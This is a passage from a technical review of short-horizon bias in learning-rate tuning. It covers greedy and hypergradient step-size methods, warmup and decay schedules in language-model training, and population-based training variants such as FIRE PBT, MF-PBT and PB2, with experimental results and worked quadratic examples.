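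Wu and colleagues used a single mini-batch for all five simulated updates in the lookahead, to remove the noise that may make small steps look good. The step sizes then became very large, and training became unstable.

The noisy quadratic helps to explain the reversal. Suppose the outer loop looks one update ahead and measures the loss on the same mini-batch that supplied the gradient. Averaged over mini-batches, the best step size is then

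$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_i h_i^2\,(A_i+\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_i h_i^3\,(A_i+\sigma_i^2)}.$$

The greedy formula has the same denominator, but its numerator lacks $\sigma_i^2$. With only one direction, the new formula always gives $1/h$, which moves the weight to the minimum of the current mini-batch's loss. Noise no longer penalizes large steps, because the outer loop evaluates the new weights on the same data.

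In the earlier two-direction example, this one-step rule gives a step size of about 1, close to the best constant value. Looking five updates ahead on one mini-batch raises it to about 1.5. The noise floor in the steep direction is then three times as high as with a step size of 1, and that direction becomes unstable at a step size of 2. In a real network, curvature changes during training, so a step size this close to the limit could easily become unstable. A short horizon can therefore make step sizes too small or too large, depending on which harmful effects appear within it.

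### Constant step sizes in language-model training

Training schedules for language models offer a larger test of whether the current loss is a good guide. The warmup-stable-decay schedule raises the step size over a short warmup, holds it constant for most of the run, and lowers it quickly near the end. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* that the loss stays higher during the constant phase than under a cosine schedule, which lowers the step size gradually throughout. The loss then drops sharply during the decay and often ends lower than under the cosine schedule.

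They explain this by comparing the loss surface to a river valley. Noise bounces the weights between steep hillsides while they drift along a gently sloping river, which is the noisy quadratic's split between steep and flat directions in another form. In the simplest case, the river is straight with a constant slope $s$. Once the bouncing has settled, the loss after $k$ updates at a constant step size $\alpha$ is roughly

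$$L_0 + \alpha\,(c - s^2 k),$$

where $c$ depends on the noise. Before update $c/s^2$, a smaller step size always gives a lower loss, so an outer loop that scored the run there would push the step size toward zero. After that update, the largest stable step size wins. A short decay before scoring removes most of the $\alpha c$ term and lets the larger step size win much earlier.

Wen and colleagues prove their results for a straight river with noise only on the hillsides, assumptions that no real network satisfies exactly. They also tested the river-valley picture on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model. They trained it at a constant step size and measured the loss along the straight line between two of its saved states. The loss dipped in the middle, as it would if the two states lay on opposite sides of a valley. When they instead decayed the step size between the two states,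 the loss fell smoothly along the line.

Practitioners have noticed the same reversal while tuning. *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of 130 million to 1.3 billion parameters, reports that a smaller step size tends to have a lower loss in the constant phase, but a larger one catches up after the decay if it trains stably. The researchers therefore looked for a large step size that caused no spikes in the loss or gradient. They also found the final result fairly insensitive to the choice. Their candidates differed by a factor of about three at most, so picking a step size by the current loss would have made their final result only slightly worse. Relying on the current loss becomes dangerous when an outer loop uses it to lower the step size by orders of magnitude.

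Some reported curves are poor evidence for the mechanism. In *MiniLingua* (2025), the loss also fell sharply during the final decay, but the developers had raised the share of high-quality data in that phase and attribute the drop to this change. *IMU-1* (2026) compares decay phases of different lengths. Training loss was 3.188 with no decay, 3.234 with decay over the last 10 percent of the run, and 3.125 with decay over the last 20 percent, which matched cosine. The river-valley account does not predict that a short decay would do worse than none, but noise in the loss readings may explain this result.

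The problem also affects comparisons between optimizers. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven optimizers on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the optimizers' loss curves could cross several times while the step size decayed. They recommend judging only final checkpoints. Even then, the ranking depended on the length of training. Muon, a recent optimizer, led on shorter runs, but two others overtook it when the models trained on at least eight times the amount of data usually considered efficient for their size. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) recommends varying model size and data per parameter separately, because a short trial run can mislead even if it uses a faithful small copy of the final model.

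### When small early steps pay off later

Warmup is a case where a short horizon favors steps that are too large. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) trained language models of 60 to 350 million parameters with different warmup lengths, followed by a constant step size. At high peak step sizes, a longer warmup was worse at first and better later. In one pair of stable runs, the run with the longer warmup overtook the other after both warmups had ended. Among runs of 128,000 updates, the best used 30,000 to 50,000 updates for warmup, far more than early results would suggest.

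Their explanation uses a quadratic without noise. In a direction with curvature $h$, a step size close to $2/h$ moves the weight almost as far to the other side of the minimum, so the error barely shrinks. Smaller steps land closer to the minimum. During a linear warmup that ends at $2/h$, the loss in that direction falls by an average factor of about 7 per update, while progress in flatter directions is slower than it would be at full step size. With a short horizon, the outer loop shortens the warmup because of this slower progress.

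Adding a final decay mostly preserved the ranking of warmup lengths, so the current loss is a fairly good guide to warmup length at a given horizon. However, a length chosen from an early measurement can still be wrong for a longer run. To address this, Topollai and Choromanska fit a formula for both effects to the first 32,000 updates and used it to choose warmups for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 updates. Their choices came within 0.0016 of the best tested loss on average, compared with 0.0138 for a warmup of about 1,000 updates.

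Short runs can also help design a complete schedule if the outer loop scores each candidate by its predicted final loss. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) fits a loss-prediction formula to at most three training runs, then searches for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss. The resulting schedule beats the cosine schedule.

Even the final loss can be measured too early if another stage of training follows. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with and without a final learning-rate decay, then fine-tuned them on example instructions and answers. Before fine-tuning, the models trained without decay had validation losses 0.071 and 0.127 higher, respectively, than those trained with the best decaying schedule.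 After fine-tuning, their average benchmark scores were 0.3 and 1.1 points higher. The 0.3-point gain could be noise, but the larger model's result suggests that $T$ should sometimes include later stages of training.

### Tuning the step size online

Hypergradient descent adjusts the step size at every update, using only the effect of the latest step on the current loss. For plain SGD, it raises $\alpha$ when two successive gradients point in similar directions and lowers it when they oppose each other. On the noisy quadratic, the average product of successive gradients is

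$$\mathbb{E}[g_t \cdot g_{t-1}] = \sum_i h_i^2A_i - \alpha\sum_i h_i^3(A_i+\sigma_i^2).$$

The hypergradient is zero exactly at the greedy step size, so hypergradient descent moves toward the same choice that does badly over a long run. *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2025) gives the first rigorous convergence theory for the method. A method with such a guarantee can still have short-horizon bias, because it can converge much more slowly than a schedule that temporarily allows a higher loss.

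Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Sutton (2024), in *MetaOptimize*, extend the horizon by minimizing a discounted sum of future losses,

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{\tau>t}\gamma^{\tau-t-1} f_\tau(w_\tau),$$

where $f_\tau$ is the loss at update $\tau$ and $w_\tau$ the weights. With $\gamma=0$, only the next loss counts and the method reduces to hypergradient descent. With $\gamma=0.999$, most of the weight falls on roughly the next 1,000 updates. Future losses are not yet available, so the algorithm keeps a running sum of past weight changes and compares it with each new gradient. If moving further in the same direction would still lower the loss, it raises the step size. The current loss thus helps to judge a long series of past steps instead of only the last one.

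In preliminary tests that Sharifnassab and colleagues report only in passing, values of $\gamma$ from 0.999 upward gave similar results and smaller values did worse, which fits the idea that short horizons are harmful. In their main experiments, which used $\gamma=1$, MetaOptimize beat well-tuned constant step sizes on CIFAR-10 and on a language model with 15 million parameters. On the language model, it did not beat a well-tuned cosine schedule within 30,000 updates. One likely reason is that the cosine schedule is set using the length of the run, whereas MetaOptimize has no information about when the final decay should begin. The tested versions also leave out second derivatives, so they only approximate how an old step affects the current loss.

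A simpler rule based on the current loss has given good results in short runs. *Dynamic Learning Rate Scheduling based on Loss Changes Leads to Faster Convergence* (Subramanian, Krishnamoorthy and Murthy, 2025) presents GreedyLR, which keeps raising the step size while the loss falls and lowers it when the loss rises. Despite its name, the rule does not choose the step size that gives the lowest next loss. After 1,000 updates, a language model with 1 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.16 with GreedyLR and 2.28 with a cosine schedule. Subramanian and colleagues also keep the step size from falling below about a tenth of its initial value, which rules out the collapse that Wu and colleagues observed. Most of their smaller experiments lasted 1,000 to 5,000 updates, so they do not test how the rule performs over much longer training.

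## Population-based training on ImageNet: decaying the learning rate too early

The outer loops described so far mostly adjust the step size by following a derivative of the loss. Population-based training (PBT) trains many networks at once, copies the ones that currently score best, and changes their settings at random, without using such a derivative. It can still lower the step size far too early, and an experiment on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs, measured how much this hurt the results.

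### How population-based training works

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced PBT, which tunes settings in about the time of a single training run. A population of workers, typically a few dozen, trains in parallel. Each worker has its own network weights and settings, such as the step size, and repeats the following cycle.

1. The worker trains its network for a number of updates with its current settings. This number is the selection interval, $K$.
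2. It evaluates the network. The resulting score is the worker's fitness, and higher is better.
3. It compares its fitness with that of the other workers. Under the most common rule, a worker in the bottom fifth of the population copies both the weights and the settings of a random worker in the top fifth. All other workers carry on unchanged.
4. A worker that has just copied another mutates the settings it received, for example by multiplying each of them by 0.8 or 1.2. It then resumes training from the copied weights.

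At the end, PBT returns the network with the highest fitness. Tracing that network's ancestry back through the copies gives a schedule of the settings its ancestors used at each stage of training.

Jaderberg and colleagues used PBT to train 32 workers to translate English into German, for 400,000 updates with selection every 2,000. Fitness was the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. PBT scored 22.65 on the test set, compared with 22.30 for a baseline whose schedule had been tuned extensively by hand and by automated search. PBT's step size started small, jumped by three orders of magnitude, and then decayed roughly exponentially. This closely resembled the baseline's schedule, although Jaderberg and colleagues thought it "more aggressive". Judging settings over intervals of half a percent of the run therefore does not always produce a bad schedule.

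However, a good final score is weak evidence about the schedule, because copying good weights helps even if the settings never change. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of copying weights and mutating settings separately, using a form of PBT to train language models on logic puzzles by reinforcement learning. Eight independent runs with well-tuned settings averaged 75.4 percent test accuracy over the last fifth of training. Eight workers that copied one another without mutating any settings averaged 77.7 percent, and the full method averaged 77.6 percent, so the entire gain came from copying. When all runs started from poor settings, mutation raised the average from 70.1 percent to 76.4 percent.

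### A truncated score without a gradient

PBT does not differentiate the fitness with respect to the settings. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) describes PBT as a two-level optimization in which the inner level makes short gradient-based updates and the outer level uses a fitness that need not be differentiable. PBT therefore does not need to store an unroll or multiply long chains of matrices. It can also tune settings that have no derivative, such as the choice between two loss functions.

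The score is truncated all the same. Jaderberg and colleagues start from the problem of finding the whole sequence of settings that gives the best final score. PBT searches for good settings one interval at a time. Chebykin (2026), in *Efficient Evolutionary Hyperparameter Optimization for Deep Learning*, writes this as a sequence of separate problems,

$$\tilde h_m = \arg\max_{h}\; g_m(h \mid \tilde h_1, \dots, \tilde h_{m-1}), \qquad m = 1, \dots, M,$$

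where $h$ stands for the settings in interval $m$ and $g_m$ for the fitness at the end of that interval. The earlier choices are already fixed. This is the same greedy procedure as cutting a run into segments and tuning each one separately, except that PBT searches by trial and error. Jaderberg and colleagues were aware of the problem and called their method "inherently greedy".

Suppose two workers start from the same weights on the two-direction quadratic from earlier, one with a step size of 1 and the other with a step size that has just mutated to 0.8. After one update, their excess losses are 5.49 and 5.33. The mutated worker has the lower loss for the first 99 updates, so PBT would select it with any selection interval up to that length. After 1,000 updates, however, the worker with the larger step size has the lower loss, 1.18 compared with 1.34.

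PBT is less greedy in practice than in the formula. Workers in the middle of the ranking survive, so a setting with mediocre results now can still do well later, and random mutation is a crude way to look for the best next score. Chebykin argues that this crudeness can be an advantage. Some variants of PBT choose new settings by Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to earlier results and uses it to predict which settings will do well. These variants optimize the same short-term objective more effectively, but they do worse than random mutation when short-term gains cause harm later.

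The mathematical theory of PBT does not remove the problem. Borghi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the average settings of a large population move toward the fittest ones. Their proof assumes selection is slow enough that the weights first reach a statistical equilibrium under each setting. On the noisy quadratic, this equilibrium is the noise floor, which is lowest for the smallest step size, so the "fittest" step size would be the smallest one available, however much it slows training.

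### The ImageNet experiment

In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), who had both worked on the original method, tested how much PBT's greediness matters. They used PBT to tune the learning rate of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, with a population of 50 workers and a selection every 2,400 updates. They also ran their own variant, FIRE PBT, which tries to judge settings by their long-term effect.

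They then trained networks by replaying the step-size schedule that each method had found. The results can be compared with those of a hand-tuned schedule.

| Source of the schedule | Test accuracy when replayed |
|---|---|
| PBT | 71.7% |
| FIRE PBT | 76.5% |
| Hand tuning | 76.6% |

The network trained with PBT's schedule misclassified 28.3 percent of the test images. That is almost five percentage points, or about a fifth, more than the network trained with either of the other schedules.

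PBT had lowered the step size too early. On ImageNet, as on the quadratic, cutting the step size soon improves the score, so workers whose step size has just mutated downward tend to win the next selection, and other workers copy them. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, call this cycle "hyperparameter collapse". Workers with larger step sizes lose to those fine-tuning their current solution, and a worker with a smaller step size is less likely to find a better solution before the next selection.

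The step size can fall quickly because mutations compound. With a factor of 0.8, as in the original paper, ten successful cuts in a row reduce it to about a tenth of its starting value. At one cut per selection, that takes 24,000 updates. Raising the step size again is harder, because a worker that does so first loses accuracy as the noise returns, and the next selection may remove it before the larger steps have had time to help.

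The replay makes this stronger evidence of short-horizon bias than a comparison of final populations would have been. Doulazmi and colleagues describe another way PBT can fail: repeated copying leaves the population with nearly identical networks stuck near the same solution. A network trained afresh does not start from those weights, so its low accuracy must come from the schedule. The lack of diversity could still have influenced which schedule PBT found.

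FIRE PBT adds to this evidence. It tuned the same setting on the same task but used a different fitness for part of the population, and found a schedule about as good as the hand-tuned one. Random mutation can therefore reach a good schedule if selection does not eliminate that schedule first. It is less clear how far the result carries over to other tasks, partly because the selection interval can strongly affect every variant of PBT, as Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) note in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*. In the translation experiment, which also tuned a step size for supervised learning, the greedy schedule did well.

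### How FIRE PBT judges long-term potential

FIRE PBT is short for Faster Improvement Rate PBT. It relies on the effect seen in the final learning-rate decay of language-model training, where lowering the step size quickly reveals progress that large steps had hidden.

FIRE PBT divides the workers into a chain of sub-populations. The first runs ordinary PBT and selects for the current score. The second is the parent of the first and can supply it with weights. The second also copies and mutates its members, but selects them by how quickly their weights improve when trained with the first sub-population's settings. A third can serve as the parent of the second in the same way, and so on. Each additional sub-population allows selection to favor settings whose benefits appear later.

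Measuring the rate of improvement requires a separate group of workers, the evaluators. An evaluator copies the weights of a parent worker and trains them with the best current settings of the child sub-population. On ImageNet, this typically means taking weights trained with a large step size and continuing with a smaller one. The parent worker continues with its own settings. If the evaluator's network performs well, its weights can replace those in the child sub-population. The final network can therefore have trained with large step sizes and then small ones, even though the first sub-population would have switched away from the large ones much earlier.

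To compare two parent workers, FIRE PBT compares the learning curves of their evaluators over the range of scores that both evaluators pass through. The parent whose evaluator improves faster over that range gets the higher fitness. This restriction matters because a weak network can usually improve faster than a strong one, since it has more left to learn.

The two-direction quadratic shows why this can work. Suppose one worker has trained for 40 updates with a step size of 1, and another with a step size of 0.13. Their excess losses are 5.12 and 4.98, so ordinary PBT ranks the second higher. Evaluators then train both sets of weights for ten more updates with a step size of 0.1.

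| Earlier step size | Loss after 40 updates | Loss after 10 more at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.12 | 4.69 |
| 0.13 | 4.98 | 4.97 |

The first network's loss falls quickly because most of the excess came from noise in the steep direction. In one update, it passes through the whole range of losses that the second network takes ten updates to cover. Without measuring the error in the flat direction, FIRE PBT would therefore favor the larger step size, which is also better for a long run.

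### When faster improvement misleads

FIRE PBT depends on the assumption that if two networks perform similarly and train with similar settings, the one that is improving faster will end up better. Doulazmi and colleagues call this assumption "quite strong" and argue that the best proxy for long-term performance is long-term performance itself.

The assumption can fail even on a noiseless quadratic, once it has three directions. In this example, the curvatures are 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, and two networks start at a loss of 1 and train with a step size of 1. The first network has half of its loss in the steepest direction and half in the flattest. The second has all of its loss in the middle direction. After ten updates, the first network's loss is 0.50 and the second's is 0.82, so the first has improved much faster. But the first network's remaining loss is all in the flattest direction, where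 it falls very slowly. The second network overtakes it at update 35, and after 200 updates the losses are 0.48 and 0.02. An evaluator that stopped after ten or twenty updates would pick the wrong network. The rate of improvement is also a short-horizon measurement, although it is usually more informative than the current score.

In real training, fast early improvement can even reverse. Xu and colleagues started eight independent runs from deliberately poor settings, including a higher learning rate and more passes over each batch of data. Accuracy rose at first, then fell substantially and did not recover. It averaged 40.9 percent near the end, compared with 75.4 percent for the well-tuned settings. This shows that a short evaluation could reward a rise that later disappears, though it does not directly refute the assumption, which only compares networks trained with similar settings, whether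 or not those settings are good. If the first sub-population had settings like these, the evaluators would use them too, and the fitness of every parent worker would depend on an unstable stretch of training.

FIRE PBT also assumes that the child's settings are a good test of how the parent's weights will perform under later settings. This is reasonable if the step size only needs to fall, because the child sub-population then already uses the smaller steps that the parent's weights will eventually need.

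It is less reasonable when the best step size first rises. In Xu and colleagues' main puzzle experiment, the population's learning rate rose early in training and fell later, and the translation schedule began with a much larger jump. Early in such a schedule, the weights still have to be trained with larger steps than the child may be using. Weights that improve quickly with small steps could become unstable once the step size grows, for example because they lie in a region of high curvature. An evaluator using the child's small step size would not detect this.

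### Reinforcement learning and the cost of evaluators

Dalibard and Jaderberg also tested FIRE PBT on reinforcement-learning tasks, where it learned faster and reached a higher final performance than both PBT and random search. The comparison with PBT is more informative because random search cannot copy the weights of lucky runs. Later support is weaker. Doulazmi and colleagues left FIRE PBT out of their comparison because of reproducibility concerns, and Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *To be greedy, or not to be*, found that no variant of PBT was consistently best.

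The method also needs many workers. Each evaluator uses as much computing power as a full training run, mainly to measure another worker's fitness, although some of its training is reused when its weights pass to the child. The remaining workers must be divided among at least two sub-populations. Jaderberg and colleagues found that ordinary PBT often gave poorer and more variable results with ten workers or fewer, and that 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains. A population of 50 can be split into groups of a useful size. Xu and colleagues had eight workers, each using four graphics processors for at least 66 hours, and splitting them would leave only two or three in each group.

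On ImageNet, this computation produced a schedule that performed about as well as the existing hand-tuned one. FIRE PBT is therefore most attractive for new tasks, where nobody has worked out a good schedule and repeated full-length runs would take too long. But on such a task, there is no hand-tuned result to compare against to check whether the method has picked the wrong settings.

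## How often to select: the horizon inside population-based training

FIRE PBT looks further ahead by estimating which weights will do well later. A simpler approach is to wait longer before each selection. The selection interval $K$ is the horizon of population-based training, because workers compete on their scores at the end of each interval. A run of $T$ updates has $T/K$ rounds of selection, so doubling the number of rounds in a run of fixed length halves the horizon. According to Chebykin, earlier papers on PBT and its variants used from 20 to 200 rounds, and none discussed the choice.

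Long intervals also have drawbacks. Poor workers train for longer before they are replaced, the schedule has fewer pieces, and there are fewer mutations to find good settings. At $K=T$, PBT becomes random search, in which every worker keeps its initial settings and the one with the best final score is selected. Random search has no short-horizon bias, but it can only find constant settings.

### What a longer interval can fix

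On the two-direction quadratic, a worker that cuts its step size from 1 to 0.8 at the start leads for 99 updates, so an interval of 100 updates would favor the larger step size. Later in the run, the same interval would be too short. After 255 updates at a step size of 1, the loss in the flat direction has fallen from 5 to 3, and a worker that cuts its step size then leads for 198 updates. After 458 updates, the flat direction's loss has fallen to 2. A worker that cuts its step size then keeps its lead however long the interval is, because too little loss remains in the flat direction to outweigh the reduction in noise.

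The cut is still premature if the run lasts 1,000 updates and ends with a quick decay. If both workers finish with ten greedy updates, which remove most of the noise, the worker that kept a step size of 1 until then ends with a loss of 0.73, compared with 0.89 for the one that switched to 0.8 at update 458. A longer interval therefore delays the mistake but doesn't always prevent it, because each selection still penalizes noise that a later decay would remove. On the quadratic, selection would favor the smallest step size even at the very long intervals that Borghi and colleagues analyze.

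### A billion steps on simulated robots

Doulazmi and colleagues tested the effect of the selection interval in Brax, a physics simulator in which agents learn to move simulated bodies. Their PBT runs had 32 workers and tuned the learning rate and a bonus for varied behavior. They selected every million steps (interactions with the simulator), an interval taken from earlier work, which gives 1,000 rounds of selection in a billion-step run.

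They compared PBT with random search, using the same number of workers and the same ranges of initial settings. If random search wins, PBT's selection and mutation must have done more harm than good. The table gives the reward of the best worker, averaged over the middle half of seven runs with different random seeds. MF-PBT is their own method, which uses several intervals at once.

| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | MF-PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion steps | PBT, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
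|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9021 | 8348 | 9266 | 17713 | 16171 | 23793 |
| Hopper | 2437 | 2542 | 2579 | 2498 | 2519 | 2819 |
| Ant | 6858 | 6820 | 7115 | 9050 | 7900 | 9654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4906 | 4914 | 5154 | 5503 | 5143 | 5837 |
| Walker2D | 3309 | 3822 | 3852 | 7005 | 3870 | 9545 |

The reversal is clearest on Walker2D, where the agent controls a two-legged body. PBT led random search by 3822 to 3309 after 50 million steps, then gained only 48 points over the next 950 million, while random search more than doubled its score. A researcher who stopped at 50 million steps, the default length for most Brax tasks, would have preferred PBT. The damage is not universal, since PBT and random search finished almost level on Hopper.

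Adding workers did not reliably help PBT. Raising the number to 80 greatly improved it on Hopper but was not enough on Walker2D, and on Humanoid it did worse with 64 workers than with 32. Doulazmi and colleagues suspect that a large population is quicker to find an attractive local optimum, such as running on one leg, and then stops exploring.

Longer intervals helped more. Most versions of PBT that selected every 10, 25 or 50 million steps beat random search. The best interval was 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah. Selection is therefore useful on these tasks, but a million steps is too short an interval for a run of this length.

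### Losing diversity when the settings never change

PBT could have stalled because selection drove the learning rate too low, or because repeated copying left all the workers near one solution. To separate these explanations, Doulazmi and colleagues fixed every worker's settings at the simulator's defaults, so that selection only copied weights. PBT could still fall behind 32 independent runs, which only the copying can explain. Choosing weights by an early score is greedy, but it is not short-horizon bias in the sense of preferring the wrong settings.

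On Walker2D and HalfCheetah, by contrast, PBT with fixed settings beat the independent runs, but its performance dropped once it also tuned the settings. This suggests that the settings collapsed. The tuned runs started from random settings instead of the defaults, so a worse start could explain part of the drop. It is unlikely to explain most of the drop on Walker2D, where random search drew its settings from the same ranges and reached 7005.

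### Several intervals at once

MF-PBT (Multiple-Frequencies PBT) divides the 32 workers into four sub-populations of eight, which select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. The slowest group therefore makes only 20 selections in a billion steps. The fast groups make quick gains, while the slow ones train with each setting for longer before evaluating it.

At each of its selections, a sub-population ranks its eight workers. The top four continue unchanged. The bottom two copy one of the top two and mutate its settings, as in ordinary PBT. The remaining two, ranked fifth and sixth, are open to migration, so they can copy a better worker from another sub-population. What they copy depends on where that worker comes from:

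- If it comes from a slower group, they take both its weights and its settings. A slower group that is ahead suggests that the faster one has been greedy.
- If it comes from a faster group, they take only its weights and use the settings of the best worker in their own group. A low learning rate that won over a million steps then cannot spread directly into a group that judges settings over 50 million.

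This protects only the settings. The slow groups still import weights that may be ahead because of greedy fine-tuning. Even so, a version that always copied settings along with weights learned more slowly and reached lower final scores than the full method, as did a version without migration. The full method scored 9545 on Walker2D, and across the tasks it roughly matched or beat PBT with any one of the four intervals.

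In one Humanoid run of three billion steps, the learning rate rose briefly and fell again early in training, then the slow groups lowered it gradually, and the fast groups finished with a steeper decay. Good schedules on the noisy quadratic also end with a steep decay. By contrast, in an ordinary PBT run on Humanoid, the learning rate collapsed, and performance stopped improving after 340 million steps.

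### What the regret guarantee covers

Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts proposed PB2 in *Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits* (2020). PB2 copies weights as PBT does, but replaces random mutation with Bayesian optimization. The paper also gives the first convergence guarantee for a method of this kind.

Let $F_m$ be the performance after interval $m$, with higher values better, and let $f_m = F_m - F_{m-1}$ be the gain during that interval. From past gains, PB2 picks settings $h_m$ that may bring a large gain next. The regret of a choice is the gain it misses,

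$$r_m = f_m(h_m^*) - f_m(h_m), \qquad h_m^* = \arg\max_h f_m(h).$$

Parker-Holder and colleagues link regret to final performance by adding up the gains over all $M$ intervals:

$$F_M - F_0 = \sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(h_m).$$

They conclude from this that minimizing total regret is equivalent to maximizing final performance. They also prove that the average regret per round tends to zero if the gain function changes slowly enough during training. This guarantee does not hold in the worst case, where the gains in one round cannot be used to predict those in the next.

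Chebykin and colleagues showed that the guarantee concerns the greedy schedule rather than the best one, and Chebykin's thesis sets out the argument in full. The sum above is correct for a complete schedule. But the gain in an interval also depends on the weights at its start, and therefore on every earlier setting, so it should read $f_m(h_m \mid h_1,\dots,h_{m-1})$. PB2 chooses one interval at a time. When it chooses $h_m$, the earlier performance $F_{m-1}$ is already fixed, and subtracting a constant does not change which setting is best:

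$$\arg\max_h f_m(h) = \arg\max_h F_m(h).$$

Each $h_m^*$ is therefore the setting with the best score at the next evaluation, and together these settings form the greedy schedule. Low regret means that PB2 does nearly as well as this schedule, but PB2 is nearly optimal only if earlier choices never restrict what later ones can achieve.

The claimed equivalence holds for complete schedules if the reference gains $f_m(h_m^*)$ are held constant. But it would hold with any constants, even the gains of a terrible reference schedule, because subtracting a schedule's gains from constants doesn't change which schedule is best. In this form, the equivalence gives no reason to think that following $h_m^*$ leads to a good final result.

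On the two-direction quadratic, a schedule with much lower regret can end at a much higher loss. If selection happens after every update, the greedy schedule has zero regret and ends at a loss of 4.78 after 1,000 updates. A constant step size of 1 has a regret of about 0.25 at every update, because a smaller step would always have removed about half of the loss in the steep direction. Its total regret is about 248, although the initial loss is only 5.5, and it ends at a loss of 1.18.

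Parker-Holder and colleagues criticized PBT for missing "late bloomers", settings that start slowly and do well later, but their own method, PB2, keeps the objective that causes this problem. PB2's theory suits tasks where one choice hardly affects what the next can achieve, such as adjusting a thermostat (Chebykin's example). In training, however, cutting the learning rate too early affects everything that follows.

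PB2 may be less greedy in practice than its guarantee, which does not account for the copying of weights. Like PBT, it usually keeps workers with middling scores. If only the best worker survived each round, an infinitely large population would follow the greedy schedule exactly.

### When a greedy search helps

Chebykin and colleagues compared PBT and FIRE PBT, which mutate settings at random, with PB2 and two later Bayesian variants, PB2-Mix and BG-PBT. When the methods tuned only the learning rate of an image classifier, the Bayesian ones usually lowered it too fast. On Fashion-MNIST, BG-PBT lowered it fastest and led after about 5,000 updates, while PB2 led after about 10,000. By the end of the 50,000 updates, PBT had passed both, and FIRE PBT, which had started worst, led.

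Results differed in reinforcement learning, where the variants tuned nine settings for Humanoid and Hopper over 150 million steps. With 100 rounds of selection, a Bayesian variant had the best final score on each task. Pursuing short-term gains more effectively helped here. Doulazmi and colleagues found that PB2 did worse than random search in the long run, but their runs lasted a billion steps or more with a similar interval between selections, so early choices had more time to do harm. The two teams also tuned different settings, so run length may only partly explain the difference.

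Chebykin and colleagues also varied the number of rounds from 3 to 100 without changing the length of the run. For classification, the Bayesian variants did well with three rounds and tended to get worse with more. PBT and FIRE PBT needed about ten rounds to find good settings by random mutation. PBT got worse at 30 rounds and FIRE PBT at 100. More rounds thus improve the search up to a point, after which the shorter horizon hurts more than the extra rounds help. The reinforcement-learning tasks showed no clear pattern.

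How long a setting is tested depends on the share of workers replaced each round as well as the interval between rounds. In most of these experiments, each round replaced the worst quarter of the workers. When the researchers replaced only the worst eighth, every variant improved on both CIFAR-10 and Humanoid at 100 rounds, but results with fewer rounds were mixed. Weaker selection lets a setting survive more rounds, which partly makes up for short intervals.

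### Restarting with a longer interval

Finding a good interval by trial and error takes several complete runs, which cancels much of the saving from using PBT. Chebykin and colleagues therefore designed iterated PBT, which changes the interval within a single run. It starts with an interval of 1 percent of the training budget and doubles it at each restart. It restarts when the smoothed best score has not risen for three rounds in a row, or when the score has improved by less than one standard deviation over the last 15 rounds.

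Restarting keeps some earlier progress. Half the workers get new random weights. The others get copies of the best weights, shrunk to a fifth of their size and mixed with a little random noise, so that training can leave its current solution without starting over. A separately drawn half of the workers also gets random settings. For the rest, Bayesian optimization chooses initial settings based on the best score that a worker's descendants reached before the next restart. That score covers many intervals, so it can favor settings that a score from a single interval would undervalue.

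The experiments covered four image-classification and four reinforcement-learning tasks, with eight workers and eight seeds per task. Iterated PBT clearly outperformed the five older variants when their intervals were untuned. It still beat four of the five when each older variant was given the best of four intervals on every task, which took four times as much computation. Tuned BG-PBT scored slightly higher than Iterated PBT, but the difference was not statistically significant.

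The best interval varied greatly between tasks. The older variants did best on Humanoid when each interval was 10 or 33 percent of the run (15 or 50 million steps), and on Hopper when it was 1 or 3.3 percent (1.5 or 5 million steps). The Humanoid result fits Doulazmi and colleagues' finding that 50 million steps worked best there, even though their runs were much longer.

In an ablation on four tasks, doubling the interval at each restart worked best, adding a fixed amount was worse, and keeping it at the initial 1 percent was worst by a substantial margin. This shows that 1 percent throughout is too short on average, but not that a growing interval beats a well-chosen constant one. The result for tuned BG-PBT suggests that a growing interval need not be better.

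The case for lengthening the interval instead of shortening it is less clear. BG-PBT had shortened it during training on some tasks, because a fixed short interval was too greedy there. On the noisy quadratic, it also seems better to start with long intervals, to protect large steps, and end with short ones, to time the decay. Restarts probably make the opposite order workable, because they partly erase the weights and let the learning rate rise again, which makes early greedy choices less permanent.

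On CIFAR-100 classification, networks trained from scratch with the schedules that iterated PBT had found reached 73.4 percent accuracy, compared with 73.0 percent in the original runs. On Humanoid, retraining with the discovered schedule lowered the score from 9272 to 6939. Much of the original Humanoid score seems to have depended on copying lucky runs within the population, so it is weaker evidence about the quality of the schedule.

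### Post-training language models

Xu and colleagues used population-based training (PBT) with language models on logic puzzles, on a mixture of mathematics, programming and other questions, and on two tests of agents that operate software. On all four, the population of eight workers had a higher average score than eight independent runs and kept its lead until the end of training, after 66 or 90 hours per worker. In a similar comparison on Walker2D, by contrast, PBT lost its lead, which exposed its greediness.

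The lead could still disappear in a longer run, as PBT's early lead on Walker2D did. It was also small for the best individual model when training started from well-tuned settings. On the logic puzzles, the worker with the best validation score scored 78.1 percent on the test, compared with 78.0 percent for the independent run chosen the same way.

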